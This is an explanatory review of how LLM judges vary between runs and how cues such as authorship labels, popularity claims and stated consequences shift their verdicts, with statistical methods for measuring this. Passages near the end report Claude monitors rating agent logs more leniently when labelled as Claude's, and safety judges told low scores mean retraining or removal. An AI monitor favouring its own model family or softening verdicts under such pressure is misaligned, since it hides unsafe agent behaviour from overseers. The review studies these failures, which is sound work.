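Even at temperature 0, a judge can return different text for the same prompt, because the probabilities it computes for each word can differ slightly between runs. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can change the last digits, and that order can depend on how many other requests the server is processing at the same time. Some models also send each word through only a few of their sub-networks, and other requests in the same batch may affect which ones. If two words are almost equally probable, a tiny difference can change which one the judge picks, and the rest of the rationale may then change too.

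Ayyagari cites these mechanisms as likely causes but did not test them. The study measured how much four judges vary at temperature 0 over ten runs, all on one cloud platform. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave different verdicts in 4.9% of pairs of runs on one set of comparisons and 5.3% on another. The rate was 5% to 10% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and only 0.13% for Claude Haiku 4.5. These rates may be underestimates, because a provider can store a response and return it when it receives the same prompt again. Ayyagari suggests adding a meaningless random string to each request to prevent this.

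Haiku's low figure depends on the experimental setup. In a pilot with 80 prompts, where it compared answers from two closely related Gemini models, it disagreed with itself in about 2.9% of pairs, more than twenty times the rate in the main experiment. The main experiment compared ten newer models with an old version of GPT-4, which probably made many of the choices easy. The method of extracting the verdict also changed between the two experiments. An experimenter therefore has to measure the repeat baseline on the same answers and with the same prompt, rather than take it from another paper.

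Some newer models, including three of the LLM judges that Lukassen and colleagues tested, do not let users set the temperature. Fixing the random seed, where a provider allows it, can make outputs repeat, but the result is still only one draw from the judge's possible verdicts. *Can You Trust LLM Judgments?* (2024) calls this "fixed randomness" and recommends varying the seed to see how stable the verdicts are.

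### How consistent judges are on repeated runs

Lukassen and colleagues sent each original prompt twice to several judges released in 2026, which gives a baseline for how often a judge's choice changes when the same prompt is repeated. The judges chose between two answers, either to real user questions or to mathematics and science questions where one answer was written to be clearer.

| Judge | Verdicts changed on repeat, user questions | Verdicts changed on repeat, mathematics and science |
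|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1.8% | 1.1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.0% | 1.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 3.6% | 0.4% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 8.9% | 2.6% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 9.3% | 0.8% |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 4.6% | 1.5% |

Newer judges are not always more repeatable than GPT-4o. All six judges were more repeatable on the mathematics and science questions, where the difference between the answers was more obvious.

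*The Coin Flip Judge?* uses fewer questions but many more runs. Yagubyan had two smaller OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, compare a pair of good answers to each of 29 questions, 50 times per question, at the default temperature of 1. The share of runs that differed from the most common verdict averaged 13.6%. The median question had a rate of 4% for one judge and 6% for the other, but eight of the 29 questions exceeded 20% for each judge, and one reached 56%. (A rate above 50% is possible because a judge could also declare a tie.) At temperature 0, the averages fell to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini.

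These figures may reflect more than chance. Yagubyan randomised the order of the two answers between runs, so a judge that prefers whichever answer comes first would change its verdict when the order changed. The answers were also deliberately close in quality, with average scores of 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10, which makes the test harder than most. Both points suggest a typical repeat baseline would be lower. The finding that instability is concentrated in a minority of questions is more likely to generalise, and Ayyagari found the same pattern. On items where Gemini 2.5 Pro changed its verdict at least once, about 40% of pairs of runs disagreed.

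Noise in individual verdicts can largely average out. Gemini 2.5 Pro had a 5% disagreement rate but put the same models in its top one, top three and top five in all ten runs. For the two Sonnet judges, however, the top three or top five differed in roughly half of the pairs of runs.

### Noise that looks like harm

A harmful flip rate can be above zero even when the cue has no effect, because a judge's verdicts can vary between runs. Suppose a judge has an 80% chance of being right about any given answer, whatever cue the prompt contains. An experimenter runs the unbiased prompt once and keeps only the cases the judge got right. When the experimenter runs the biased prompt on those cases, the judge will get 20% of them wrong, and the experimenter will report that as the harmful flip rate.

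This happens because the experimenter selected cases that the judge may have gotten right by luck. Of the cases where the first verdict was wrong, 80% will turn right on the next run. Out of 1,000 cases overall, about 160 right verdicts turn wrong and 160 wrong verdicts turn right, so accuracy stays at 80%. Noise alone produces equal numbers of harmful and helpful flips on average, even when the rates of the two kinds of flip differ widely.

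For each judge, Zhou and colleagues report counts pooled from 4,504 comparisons across twelve kinds of bias.

| Judge | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Harmful flip rate | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 1,087 | 118 | 35.2% | −21.5 points |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 384 | 291 | 10.2% | −2.1 points |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | 437 | 340 | 12.4% | −2.2 points |

For GPT-3.5-Turbo, noise can explain only a small part of the harmful flips, because so few verdicts flipped in the other direction. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, noise could explain up to about three quarters of them. The added features may also have corrected some verdicts, but the harmful flip rate can't separate these explanations because its formula includes no baseline from repeated runs. McNemar's test gives p below 0.001 for all three judges, so the accuracy losses are real, but for the last two judges, a harmful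 flip rate above 10% overstates the size of the loss.

Taking a majority vote reduces random changes in the verdict but does not eliminate them. Brown and colleagues ran each prompt three times and took the majority verdict. They then added a cue that contradicted that verdict and attributed any change to the cue. A judge that is right in 80% of runs has a correct majority of three about 90% of the time. So even if it ignores the cue, about 10% of its initially correct majorities will turn wrong in the next three runs, and these changes will be wrongly attributed to the cue. The error is smaller if the judge is more consistent than this on most items, as it may be. It could be measured by taking a second majority without the cue and comparing it with the first.

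### Running each prompt several times

Running each prompt several times gives an estimate of how often the judge passes an answer, rather than a single verdict. If an answer passes in 9 of 10 runs under the unbiased prompt and 6 of 10 under the biased prompt, the difference is −30 percentage points. A majority vote would be a pass under both prompts and would not show this change. Averaging the runs is therefore better for measuring a cue's effect, though voting is useful for getting a stable verdict.

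Majority voting can require many runs. In Yagubyan's data, a single run matched the majority of all 50 runs 86.6% of the time. Reaching about 90% agreement took three runs, and reaching 95% took eleven. But the 15 least stable questions needed 15 runs to reach 90%, and 50 runs were not enough to reach 95%. For Bellibatlu and colleagues' clinical agents, taking the majority of five runs removed 39% of the disagreement (95% confidence interval 18% to 64%).

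Finding out which answers a cue affects requires repeated runs of both prompts. For estimating the average gap, it is often better to use the same number of runs to test many different answers, running each prompt once per answer. Adding new answers reduces both the uncertainty from noise and the uncertainty from having tested only some of the possible answers.

### Numerical scores

When the judge gives scores, the gap is the average of the differences $d_i = b_i - u_i$, and the simplest test is a paired t-test on these differences. Suppose the first judge also scores the 200 answers from 1 to 10, the cue raises the scores by 0.2 points on average, and the differences have a standard deviation of 1.2. The standard error is $1.2/\sqrt{200}$, about 0.085, so the 95% confidence interval for the gap is roughly 0.03 to 0.37.

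Averaging scores treats the step from 4 to 5 as equal to the step from 8 to 9. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the differences by size, is less sensitive to a few very large changes. For scales with few steps, an ordinal model, like the one fitted to judges that see peer opinions, does not treat the steps as equal. Reporting the average absolute difference as bias is a mistake, because positive and negative differences cannot cancel, so noise inflates the average.

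A judge's scores are much noisier at higher temperatures. *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026) had a judge score 30 responses five times at each of three temperatures. The standard deviation of the five scores averaged 0.07 at temperature 0, 0.59 at 0.5 and 1.01 at 1. The average scores still ranked the responses in almost the same order at all three temperatures.

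A related measure is the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between answers. For single scores, Yagubyan found 0.58 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.77 for GPT-4.1-mini. These values are low because almost all the answers were good, so there were few lasting differences between them. The same judges would get higher values on a mixture of good and bad answers. The typical deviation between runs, about 0.6 points on the 10-point scale, is more useful for planning. It gives a single score a margin of error of about 1.2 points, so the difference between one 8 and one 9 means little.

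### Questions, sample sizes and many tests

The calculations so far treat the 200 answers as independent. If they are four answers to each of 50 questions, a cue that changes the judge's verdict on one answer may also change it on the other three. In the extreme case, the 20 changes in one direction come from five questions and the 8 in the other direction from two. The evidence is then a split of five questions to two, which gives a p-value of 0.45 instead of 0.036.

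The same issue arises when one answer appears with several cues. Lukassen and colleagues used 5,268 prompts to test notes about an assistant's identity, but the prompts came from only 439 questions. To get confidence intervals, they drew random samples of whole questions, with all their prompts, and recomputed the result 10,000 times. For their significance test, they shuffled verdicts within each question. If the cue has no effect, the repeated run is interchangeable with the runs that contain a cue, so they picked one of these verdicts at random to serve as the repeat and counted how often this gave an excess as large as the real one. Another solution is a regression with a separate baseline for each question, which *Judging the Judges* (2026) uses to compare ways of reducing bias.

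In McNemar's test, the number of changed verdicts matters more than the number of answers. Five changes in the same direction give a p-value of 0.0625, so at least six are needed to get below 0.05. This limit affected *A Reliability Assessment of LALM Audio Judges for Full-Duplex Voice Agents* (2026), which compared an AI judge with human judges on groups of eight or fewer recordings. Only two of its 48 comparisons were significant, both with splits of 8 to 0.

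For the running example, if the true flip rate is 14% and the true gap is 6 points, an experiment with 200 answers will detect the gap only about three times in five. Detecting it four times in five, the usual target, takes about 300 answers. A true gap of 3 points would take about 1,200. With less noise, such as a flip rate of only 8%, the 6-point gap would take about 170.

Experiments often test many cues on many judges. With 12 cues and 5 judges, about three of the 60 tests will have p-values below 0.05 even if no cue affects any judge. *Judging the Judges* reports seven McNemar tests without correction. If the tests were independent and there were no real effects, the chance of at least one false positive would be 30%. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is a common remedy, which limits the expected share of false positives among the results called significant. The experimenter ranks the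 p-values from smallest to largest and compares each with 0.05 times its rank divided by the number of tests. The last p-value that is no greater than its threshold is called significant, along with all those ranked before it. In a set of 60 tests, the example's p-value of 0.036 would be significant only if at least 44 of the tests were.

A significant effect can still be too small to matter, so Lukassen and colleagues called a result a bias only if the whole 95% interval for the excess was above 5 points. The example would fail the same rule if it were applied to the gap, because its interval starts at 0.9. With this rule, a noisy judge can appear to have few biases just because its intervals are wide. Solar Decide, a typed decision model, had the fewest confirmed biases of the eight, but it changed about one in ten verdicts on repeated user questions, and seven of its twelve tests were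 inconclusive.

### What item response theory adds

A gap depends on the answers in the test as well as on the judge. If most answers are clearly good or clearly bad, a cue that makes the judge more lenient will change few verdicts. Item response theory, which comes from educational testing, offers a way to separate the two. Choi and colleagues apply one of its models to LLM judges that give scores. For answer $j$ under prompt version $p$, the probability of a score of at least $k$ is

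$$P(Y_{pj} \geq k) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_p(\theta_j-\beta_{pk})}}$$

Here $\theta_j$ is the quality of the answer, which is the same for all versions of the prompt. The threshold $\beta_{pk}$ is the quality at which the judge has a 50% chance of giving a score of $k$ or more, so a higher threshold means a stricter judge. The discrimination $\alpha_p$ measures how sharply the scores respond to quality.

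If a cue lowers the threshold of a pass-or-fail judge with a discrimination of 2 from 0 to −0.5, an answer with quality 0 goes from a 50% to a 73% chance of passing, but one with quality 2 goes only from 98% to 99%. The same increase in leniency produces a gap of 23 points for one answer and 1 point for the other. Lukassen and colleagues found a similar pattern in typed decision models. For most cues, 30% of the verdicts given with a probability below 0.6 flipped, compared with 3% of those above 0.9. An emotional tone, or a citation on the better answer, flipped even confident verdicts.

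The model can also separate two effects a prompt can have on a judge. A change in the thresholds makes the judge stricter or more lenient, while a drop in discrimination makes it worse at telling good answers from bad ones and can leave the gap at zero.

Choi and colleagues compared an original judging prompt with versions that had typing errors, extra line breaks or synonyms, using seven judges at temperature 0. They did not test cues. From the fitted model they computed two measures: how much the judge's behaviour varies between versions (ideally below 0.10), and how much of the variation in estimated quality is real rather than uncertainty in the estimate (ideally above 0.70). No judge met both standards on all 20 criteria. Results depended heavily on the criterion. For example, Gemini 2.5 Flash had a variation between versions of 0.03 when rating the helpfulness of responses and 1.08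 when rating their complexity. More detailed instructions often helped. When GPT-4o rated how natural a dialogue was, they reduced this variation from 0.28 to 0.10, and also asking for step-by-step reasoning reduced it to 0.01.

The second measure depends partly on the rating scale. When rating whether a dialogue was understandable, six of the seven judges had their lowest value and none exceeded 0.53. That rating was yes-or-no, which carries less information than a score from 1 to 5. When Choi and colleagues replaced a three-point scale for naturalness with a five-point one, GPT-4o's value rose from 0.57 to 0.95.

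The model estimates quality, $\theta_j$, for each judge from that judge's own scores under four nearly identical prompts. If the judge overrates long answers under all four, the model will treat length as quality. Applied to paired prompts, the method could measure how a cue changes a judge's strictness and discrimination, but only relative to the judge's behavior without the cue.

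## What labels about authorship, authority and popularity do to verdicts

The simplest cues are labels that state who wrote an answer, which authority supports it or how many people prefer it. Their measured effects range from a shift of less than 0.1 points on a ten-point scale to a judge choosing the answer favoured by the label nine times in ten. Much of this variation depends on how well the judge can assess the answers without the label.

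### Popularity, identity and model names in CALM

The 2024 framework CALM covers twelve possible sources of bias: the order of the answers, their length and emotional tone, citations, flawed reasoning, the names of well-known models, majority opinion, irrelevant details, whether the author belongs to a minority, knowing that an answer has been refined, whether the judge wrote the answer itself, and an instruction to reason step by step.

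Only some of these tests leave the answers unchanged. For majority opinion, irrelevant details and minority identity, Ye and colleagues added a sentence to the instructions, for example that 90% of people believe the first answer is better. For model names, they put a name beside each answer. For the citation test, however, they inserted an invented reference into the answer itself. A fabricated source is a real fault, so a judge that reacts to it may be responding to a worse answer.

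Each judge gave a first verdict on a pair of answers, then a second on the identical prompt (for the repeat baseline) and a third on the altered one. These are the percentages of verdicts that differed from the first, at temperature 0.7:

| Judge | Identical prompt | Model names | Majority opinion | Minority identity | Invented citation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 9.4 | 13.8 | 31.2 | 32.1 | 33.8 |
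| GPT-4-Turbo | 14.4 | 14.2 | 36.2 | 14.5 | 15.4 |
| GPT-4o | 7.5 | 13.2 | 20.9 | 18.6 | 21.3 |
| GLM-4 | 11.6 | 16.5 | 31.0 | 21.2 | 20.4 |
| Claude 3.5 | 8.5 | 12.5 | 39.0 | 8.6 | 13.5 |
| Qwen2-72B | 9.6 | 12.3 | 29.0 | 17.4 | 22.1 |

The claim about majority opinion changed every judge's verdicts at least 13 percentage points more often than repetition did. Model names raised the rate of changed verdicts by less than 6 points over repetition for every judge. Resistance to one label is a poor guide to resistance to another. Claude 3.5 was the steadiest of the six judges when shown model names and the least steady when shown the majority claim.

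Ye and colleagues also varied the percentage of people who supposedly preferred an answer, and found that it made little difference overall. If the judges had treated the claim as evidence, a larger majority would probably have affected their verdicts more.

The tests of popularity, identity and citations used only 150 pairs each, so each flip rate has a margin of error of up to eight percentage points. The flip rate also ignores direction, so a judge that switches away from the answer labelled popular could get the same figure as one that switches toward it.

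### Popularity and authority in JudgeBiasBench

JudgeBiasBench, the 2026 benchmark by Zhou and colleagues, does record direction, because every cue favours the answer that human annotators rejected. Its popularity test uses 500 pairs. It adds a statement that most people prefer the worse answer, without changing either answer. For the authority test, Gemini 2.0 Flash rewrote both answers in 380 pairs, weakening or removing appeals to authority in the better one and adding them to the worse one. The table shows harmful flip rates in percent.

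| Judge | Popularity claim | Appeals to authority |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 43.6 | 28.2 |
| JudgeLM-7B | 40.8 | 28.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.0 | 20.9 |
| Kimi-K2 | 22.6 | 5.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 21.7 | 12.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.5 | 3.1 |
| Selene-1-Mini | 18.6 | 21.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 15.1 | 10.6 |
| o4-mini | 8.8 | 5.6 |

Popularity appears to be the stronger cue for eight of these nine judges, but the two columns come from different kinds of pairs. After the rewriting, Zhou and colleagues kept an authority pair only if Gemini 2.5 Pro still agreed with the human preference, which removed many close pairs. They kept all 500 popularity pairs. Before any cue was added, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was right on 84.5% of the authority pairs and 74.0% of the popularity pairs. Judges flip more often on close pairs, whether because of a cue or by chance, and these rates include both kinds of flip.

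Comparing judges within a column is fairer. Models that reason at length before answering, such as o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1, had the lowest rates under the popularity claim. JudgeLM-7B and Selene-1-Mini, trained specifically to judge, had no clear advantage over general models.

The benchmark also tests identity by putting a sentence such as "I am a woman" at the start of the better answer. o4-mini's harmful flip rates were 18.9% for gender and 25.5% for race, higher than for the popularity claim. One reward model reached 55.0% for race. These flips may be due to prejudice, or to an answer about arithmetic being slightly worse when it opens with a remark about its author. A placebo sentence such as "I am writing this on a Tuesday" would have helped to separate the two explanations.

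### The nationality of an author

The largest experiment on stated authorship is *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (Germani and Spitale, 2025), from the University of Zurich. Four models (o3-mini, DeepSeek Reasoner, Grok 2 and Mistral Large) wrote 4,800 short statements on 24 contested topics, from vaccination mandates to the war in Ukraine. Each model then rated every statement under ten conditions, for a total of 192,000 ratings. The figures here come from the preprint, which *Science Advances* published in November 2025 as *Source framing triggers systematic bias in large language models*.

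The judge had to rate its agreement with the text from 0 to 1 and give a very short explanation. The unbiased prompt named no source. The other nine prompts added a phrase such as "written by a person from China". They attributed the text to a person, a person from China, France or the US, an unspecified language model, or one of the four models by name. "Written by a person" works as a placebo because it has almost the same form as the Chinese label but no nationality.

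When the statements had no source attached, average agreement was above 90% for every combination of judge and writer. Attributing them to a person from China lowered DeepSeek's agreement by 6.2 percentage points across all topics. The effect was concentrated in the three political topics (Taiwan, Ukraine and Gaza).

| Judge | Change in agreement on political topics, "a person from China" against no source |
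|---|---|
| DeepSeek Reasoner | −24.4 points |
| Grok 2 | −14.2 points |
| Mistral Large | −4.5 points (not significant) |
| o3-mini | −2.6 points |

Mistral's change was not significant, although it was larger than o3-mini's, which was. This could be because Germani and Spitale used a test that ranks the ratings from both conditions together and ignores which ratings belong to the same statement. If Mistral's agreement fell sharply on a few statements and stayed the same on the rest, the average would fall but the ranks would hardly change.

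The models' explanations suggest that they judged statements partly by whether they fit the policies of the author's country. DeepSeek's agreement with a statement supporting Taiwan's sovereignty was 85% when it was attributed to "a person" and 0% when it was attributed to someone from China. Its explanation was that the statement did not fit the One-China principle. Similarly, Grok 2's agreement with a statement in favour of universal public healthcare fell from 95% to 0% when it was attributed to "a person from the USA", and its explanation was that the proposal did not match the American system.

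In both cases the judge seems to have assessed whether one would expect such a person to hold the view. Germani and Spitale themselves propose that the model takes the position it expects of the author and rates the text from that position. They also consider that post-training may have rewarded models for following official positions on sensitive subjects. A general bias against Chinese authors fits the data less well, because the label had no visible effect on environmental topics and raised DeepSeek's agreement on Gaza by 1.2 points.

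The experiment shows that a few words about the author can change which question a model answers. It does not measure how large the effect would be for a judge grading mathematics or summaries, because the model was asked to rate its agreement with a political opinion rather than the quality of an answer. A request to rate agreement leaves more room to substitute a different question than a marking scheme would.

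The label "an LLM" had far smaller effects than nationality. It lowered agreement by 0.9 points for Mistral, 0.5 for DeepSeek and 0.3 for Grok 2, and raised it by 0.6 for o3-mini. The university's own article, UZH News' *AI Evaluates Texts Without Bias*, quotes Spitale as seeing "a built-in distrust of machine-generated content", which is strong wording for differences of less than one point. Mistral, DeepSeek and Grok 2 also agreed slightly less when the label was "a person", so part of the drop may come from naming any source.

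UZH News relays advice to run each question twice, once with the source and once without. A press release on the science news service idw adds that a changed result probably indicates a bias, and suggests giving the judge a rubric covering evidence, logic, clarity and counter-arguments to keep the verdict based on the content. Running both prompts is sensible, but the user also needs a baseline from repeating the same prompt.

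### Notes attached to computer programs

Code is useful for testing judges because running it can establish which answer is correct. *Bias in the Loop* (Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard, 2026) used 5,352 pairs from an existing benchmark, each with one correct and one incorrect answer. The tasks were writing code (2,103 pairs), repairing code (2,409) and generating tests (840). For test generation, the judge has to say which of two proposed tests gives the right output. The three judges were Qwen3-4B, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B and a GPT model whose version the paper does not specify.

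Zhao and colleagues count twelve biases. One is the order of the answers, and the other eleven are notes in the prompt meant to favour the first answer. Most notes describe both answers. The model-name note, for instance, attributes the first to "the well-known model 'AlphaCode2'" and the second to an anonymised system. Each pair appears in both orders, so the note favours the correct answer in one prompt and the incorrect answer in the other.

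Here are the results for Qwen2.5-Coder-3B on writing code. The last column follows from the two accuracies.

| Note about the first answer | Accuracy when the first is correct | Accuracy when the second is correct | First answer chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.0% | 44.3% | 58% |
| Confident, constructive tone | 92.6% | 8.4% | 92% |
| Refined revision | 86.9% | 16.8% | 85% |
| Follows an expert handbook | 78.1% | 23.9% | 77% |
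| From a well-known model | 66.1% | 38.7% | 64% |
| 90% of developers preferred the style | 58.3% | 47.2% | 56% |
| Extended, highly detailed response | 30.4% | 72.1% | 29% |

With the note about tone, this judge chose the first answer 92% of the time, almost regardless of which was correct. An experimenter who had tested only pairs with the correct answer first would have seen accuracy rise from 61% to 93% and might have recommended the note as an improvement.

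Two of the notes made the judge less likely to choose the answer they were supposed to help. Claiming popularity slightly reduced the share of first answers chosen, and describing the response as highly detailed halved it. Experimenters therefore have to measure whether a label helps or hurts an answer, since the effect may be the opposite of what they expect.

However, the judge was right only 52.6% of the time without a note, averaged over the two orders. This is barely better than guessing, so its accuracy had little room to fall. Qwen3-4B was right about 71% of the time, and the note about tone increased how often it chose the first answer only from 46% to 55%. This comparison needs caution because Qwen3-4B gave a usable verdict on only 44% of prompts overall. The accuracies exclude the other prompts, which may be the harder ones.

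The judge's verdicts became more repeatable as it became more biased, so a developer who chose a prompt for its stable verdicts would have chosen the worst one. When Zhao and colleagues ran the identical prompt twice, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B gave the same verdict on 59% of the code-writing pairs without a note and on 86% with the note about tone. On test generation, repeatability rose from 50% to 81%.

Because of the cost, Zhao and colleagues report the GPT judge's accuracy only for cases where the first answer is correct, so all the notes were attached to correct answers. On test generation, accuracy fell from 77.46% without a note to 62.51% with a note attributing the first answer to the well-known model. The paper's introduction attributes this same fall to the distraction note, which mentions rich formatting and engaging trivia, but the detailed results give 60.96% for that note. The popularity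 claim lowered accuracy to 62.83%.

These falls are too large to be due to chance. The GPT judge changed about 30% of its test-generation verdicts when run again, but over 840 pairs noise of that size gives the average an error of only about two points. The cause of the falls is less clear. The label may have pushed the judge away from the answer it described, in which case accuracy would have risen when the correct answer came second. Or the extra text may have made the judge worse at the task in both orders. The missing half of the experiment, with the correct answer second, would distinguish these explanations. On code repair, the same model-name note raised accuracy from 82.9% to 86.3%, so the direction of the effect varied between tasks even for one judge.

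#### Which notes are irrelevant?

Several notes contain claims about quality. One describes the first answer as "a refined revision edited for clarity and correctness" and the second as an unrefined draft. Another describes the first as having "detailed step-by-step reasoning" and the second as having only a conclusion. If a colleague described two programs this way, we could reasonably expect the first to have fewer mistakes. The authority note is borderline, since following an expert handbook may be some evidence of quality. The model name, the popularity claim and a note that the first answer came from the judge's own model family are closer to pure labels, though a model's name can also indicate how good its programs usually are.

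A judge that uses a claim about quality to settle a close call is therefore not obviously biased. But Qwen2.5-Coder-3B preferred the incorrect program more than 80% of the time when the note called it a refined revision, even though the programs were in the prompt. Whether or not the claim was relevant, the model failed to check it.

The notes also differ from the paper's description of them, in which the step-by-step test adds an actual reasoning trace to the first answer and the citation test adds a reference to a standard. The printed prompts only assert that the first answer has these qualities. A judge that looked for the reasoning and did not find it could fairly mark the answer down.

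This problem affects which results one can use. The largest effects in the table come from the notes about tone, detail, refinement and the handbook, all of which can be read as descriptions of the answer. The two purest labels had much smaller effects on this judge. The model name moved its choices by about five points, and the popularity claim moved them by about three in the opposite direction.

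### Judges told that their own model wrote the answer

A judge may score its own answers higher because of their style or because it can identify them as its own. CALM's test does not separate these causes. Ye and colleagues compared the score a judge gave its own answers with the scores other judges gave them. Qwen2 gave its own answers 7.64 out of 10 and the other judges gave them 6.58, but a judge that scores every model's answers higher than other judges do would also show this difference.

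Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes a test that varied only the authorship label. Anthropic often uses Claude models to review logs of other Claude models, so leniency towards those models could hide unsafe behaviour. The test used artificial logs of an AI agent at work, some of which showed the agent doing something unacceptable, such as giving itself extra permissions or misleading the user. The judge scored the safety of the behaviour on a ten-point scale, using a prompt that attributed the log to either Claude or another frontier model.

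In fact, a smaller model that was not one of the judges had produced every log. The judges had no writing of their own to recognise, so any difference in scores had to come from the label or from noise.

Claude Haiku 4.5 gave measurably higher scores to logs labelled as Claude's, especially when its system prompt identified it as Claude. Sonnet 4.6 noticeably favoured these logs in three of four variants of the test. For Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, the difference was below 0.2 points, and for an earlier version of Mythos Preview it was below 0.1 and not significantly different from zero.

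Both prompts carried a label, so the test would not detect whether naming any frontier model made a judge more lenient. A small average shift can also hide larger shifts on ambiguous logs, because a judge has little room for leniency when the agent plainly lies. Reporting clear and borderline cases separately would help reveal those larger shifts.

In the Zurich experiment, three of the four judges showed the opposite tendency, agreeing slightly less with statements they were told they had written. However, the label for DeepSeek was "Deepseek Reasoner, a LLM from China", so for that judge the effect of its own name can't be separated from the effect of the country.

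### How far the results apply to newer judges

Nearly all of these judges are old or small by the standards of late 2026, so their numbers are poor estimates for current ones. GPT-3.5-Turbo had five times the harmful flip rate of o4-mini under the same popularity claim. The larger and more recent models in Anthropic's test also showed little or no favouritism. But stronger judges can still be swayed. Claude 3.5 was generally the most robust judge in CALM, yet it changed the most verdicts under the claim about majority opinion. The GPT judge in *Bias in the Loop* was far more accurate than the small Qwen models, but a model's name still lowered its accuracy by 15 points.

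The finding that labels matter most when the judge is unsure probably generalizes. On test generation, the GPT judge lost 8 points on easy pairs, 19 on medium ones and 15 on hard ones because of the model name. Zhao and colleagues also looked at the probabilities behind Qwen2.5-Coder-3B's choices on two pairs. On the easy pair with the correct answer first, a favourable note changed nothing, because the judge already gave that answer a probability of 1. On the hard pair, the same note raised the correct answer's probability from 0.01 to 0.71 and reversed the verdict.

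A stronger judge is confident about more pairs, so a label should change fewer of its verdicts on an old benchmark. But people also use stronger judges for harder comparisons, such as between two good models whose answers are almost equal in quality. On those pairs, a current judge may be as uncertain as GPT-4o was on the pairs used in 2024, and results from easy benchmarks would then understate the effect of a label.

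The results for small judges also still matter. Zhao and colleagues chose models with 3 and 4 billion parameters because companies and research groups run judges of that size on their own machines to save money or keep data private. For these groups, the result for the 3-billion-parameter judge that followed a note 92% of the time is more relevant than any result from a frontier model.

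## What peer opinions and stated consequences do to verdicts

Besides labels, which are claims about an answer or its author, a judging prompt can include other context, such as what will happen to a model that scores badly, what other people said about the question, or how someone graded earlier answers. Experiments from 2026 tested all three, and verdicts on identical answers changed in each.

### Telling a judge what its scores will lead to

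Gupta and colleagues wrote three biased prompts for safety judges. In the first, they told the judge that low-scoring models would be retrained; in the second, that low-scoring models would be permanently removed; and in the third, that high-scoring models would reach millions of users. They expected the two threats to make judges lenient, especially the threat of removal, and the promise of users to make them strict. The judges evaluated 1,520 fixed answers to requests from HarmBench and WildGuard, two collections of attempts to elicit harmful behaviour, and to general questions from MT-Bench. The answers for each benchmark were divided equally among good answers, refusals, subtly harmful answers and overtly harmful ones.

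The subtly harmful answers generally moved most. These are the percentages that each judge called unsafe on the two safety benchmarks:

| Judge | Benchmark | Unbiased | Retraining | Removal | Deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | HarmBench | 38.7 | 32.7 | 33.3 | 34.7 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | WildGuard | 41.3 | 41.3 | 43.3 | 43.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | HarmBench | 33.1 | 26.0 | 30.8 | 23.3 |
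| DeepSeek-R1-32B | WildGuard | 34.9 | 33.3 | 28.4 | 37.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | HarmBench | 38.7 | 32.7 | 33.3 | 31.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | WildGuard | 43.3 | 40.7 | 40.0 | 39.3 |

The largest fall, from 33.1% to 23.3%, came with the promise of deployment rather than a threat. On WildGuard, the same prompt slightly raised the same judge's figure. On HarmBench, the threat of removal also changed all three judges' figures less than the threat of retraining, although removal is the more drastic outcome. This pattern would be odd if the judges were weighing the consequences.

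Gupta and colleagues report average gaps of 2.2 to 3.5 percentage points towards leniency across both benchmarks and all four kinds of answer, depending on the judge and the prompt. Their detailed results give smaller averages, from 0.3 to 2.6 points. For example, the reported average fall under the promise of deployment is 3.0 points, but the recomputed figure is 1.2. The reported averages for Qwen2.5-72B match those for HarmBench alone, so WildGuard may have been left out of part of the calculation. Over all judges and prompts, the average fall is 2.7 points on HarmBench and 0.5 on WildGuard.

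#### Recounting the 72 results

The main significance test counts directions. Three judges, two safety benchmarks, four kinds of answer and three biased prompts make 72 gaps. Gupta and colleagues count 58 that are zero or negative, and compare this with 72 tosses of a fair coin, which gives a p-value below 0.001. Their detailed tables contain 56 such gaps, and ten of those are exactly zero:

| Benchmark | Fewer called unsafe | No change | More called unsafe |
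|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 30 | 3 | 3 |
| WildGuard | 16 | 7 | 13 |

Counting a zero as lenient makes little sense, because six of the ten zeros come from refusals that Qwen2.5-72B did not call unsafe under any prompt. Without the zeros, 46 gaps fell and 16 rose, still far from an even split.

But each run of the unbiased prompt is the baseline for three gaps, so the gaps are not independent. If that run produced a few extra "unsafe" verdicts by chance, all three gaps would be negative. Averaging each set of three leaves 24 results, of which 17 are negative, five are positive and two are zero. A one-sided sign test on these gives a p-value of about 0.008. HarmBench accounts for 11 of the negative results and none of the positive ones. WildGuard has six negative results and five positive, and three of the negative ones come from DeepSeek-V3. So there is decent evidence of a shift on HarmBench,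 but not much evidence that it extends to WildGuard.

A shift towards leniency isn't always a mistake. Qwen2.5-72B called 10.0% of the good HarmBench answers unsafe under the unbiased prompt and 7.3% under each biased one. Those changes were presumably corrections. Half of the 72 gaps concern good answers or refusals, where fewer "unsafe" verdicts mean fewer false alarms.

#### Was it the consequences?

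The experiment had no placebo, so the heading and extra text that all three biased prompts share could also have shifted the verdicts. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) attached irrelevant labels to pairs of answers from the same model, and the labels alone shifted the verdicts of most of its judges.

On MT-Bench, which the 72-gap test leaves out, all three biased prompts made all three judges call more refusals unsafe. DeepSeek-V3's rate rose from 55.0% to as much as 66.3%. Refusing an ordinary question endangers nobody, so DeepSeek-V3 was probably using "unsafe" to mean "bad". The increases fit poorly with Gupta and colleagues' suggestion that mentioning consequences makes a judge avoid conflict, since such a judge should have become more lenient toward these refusals.

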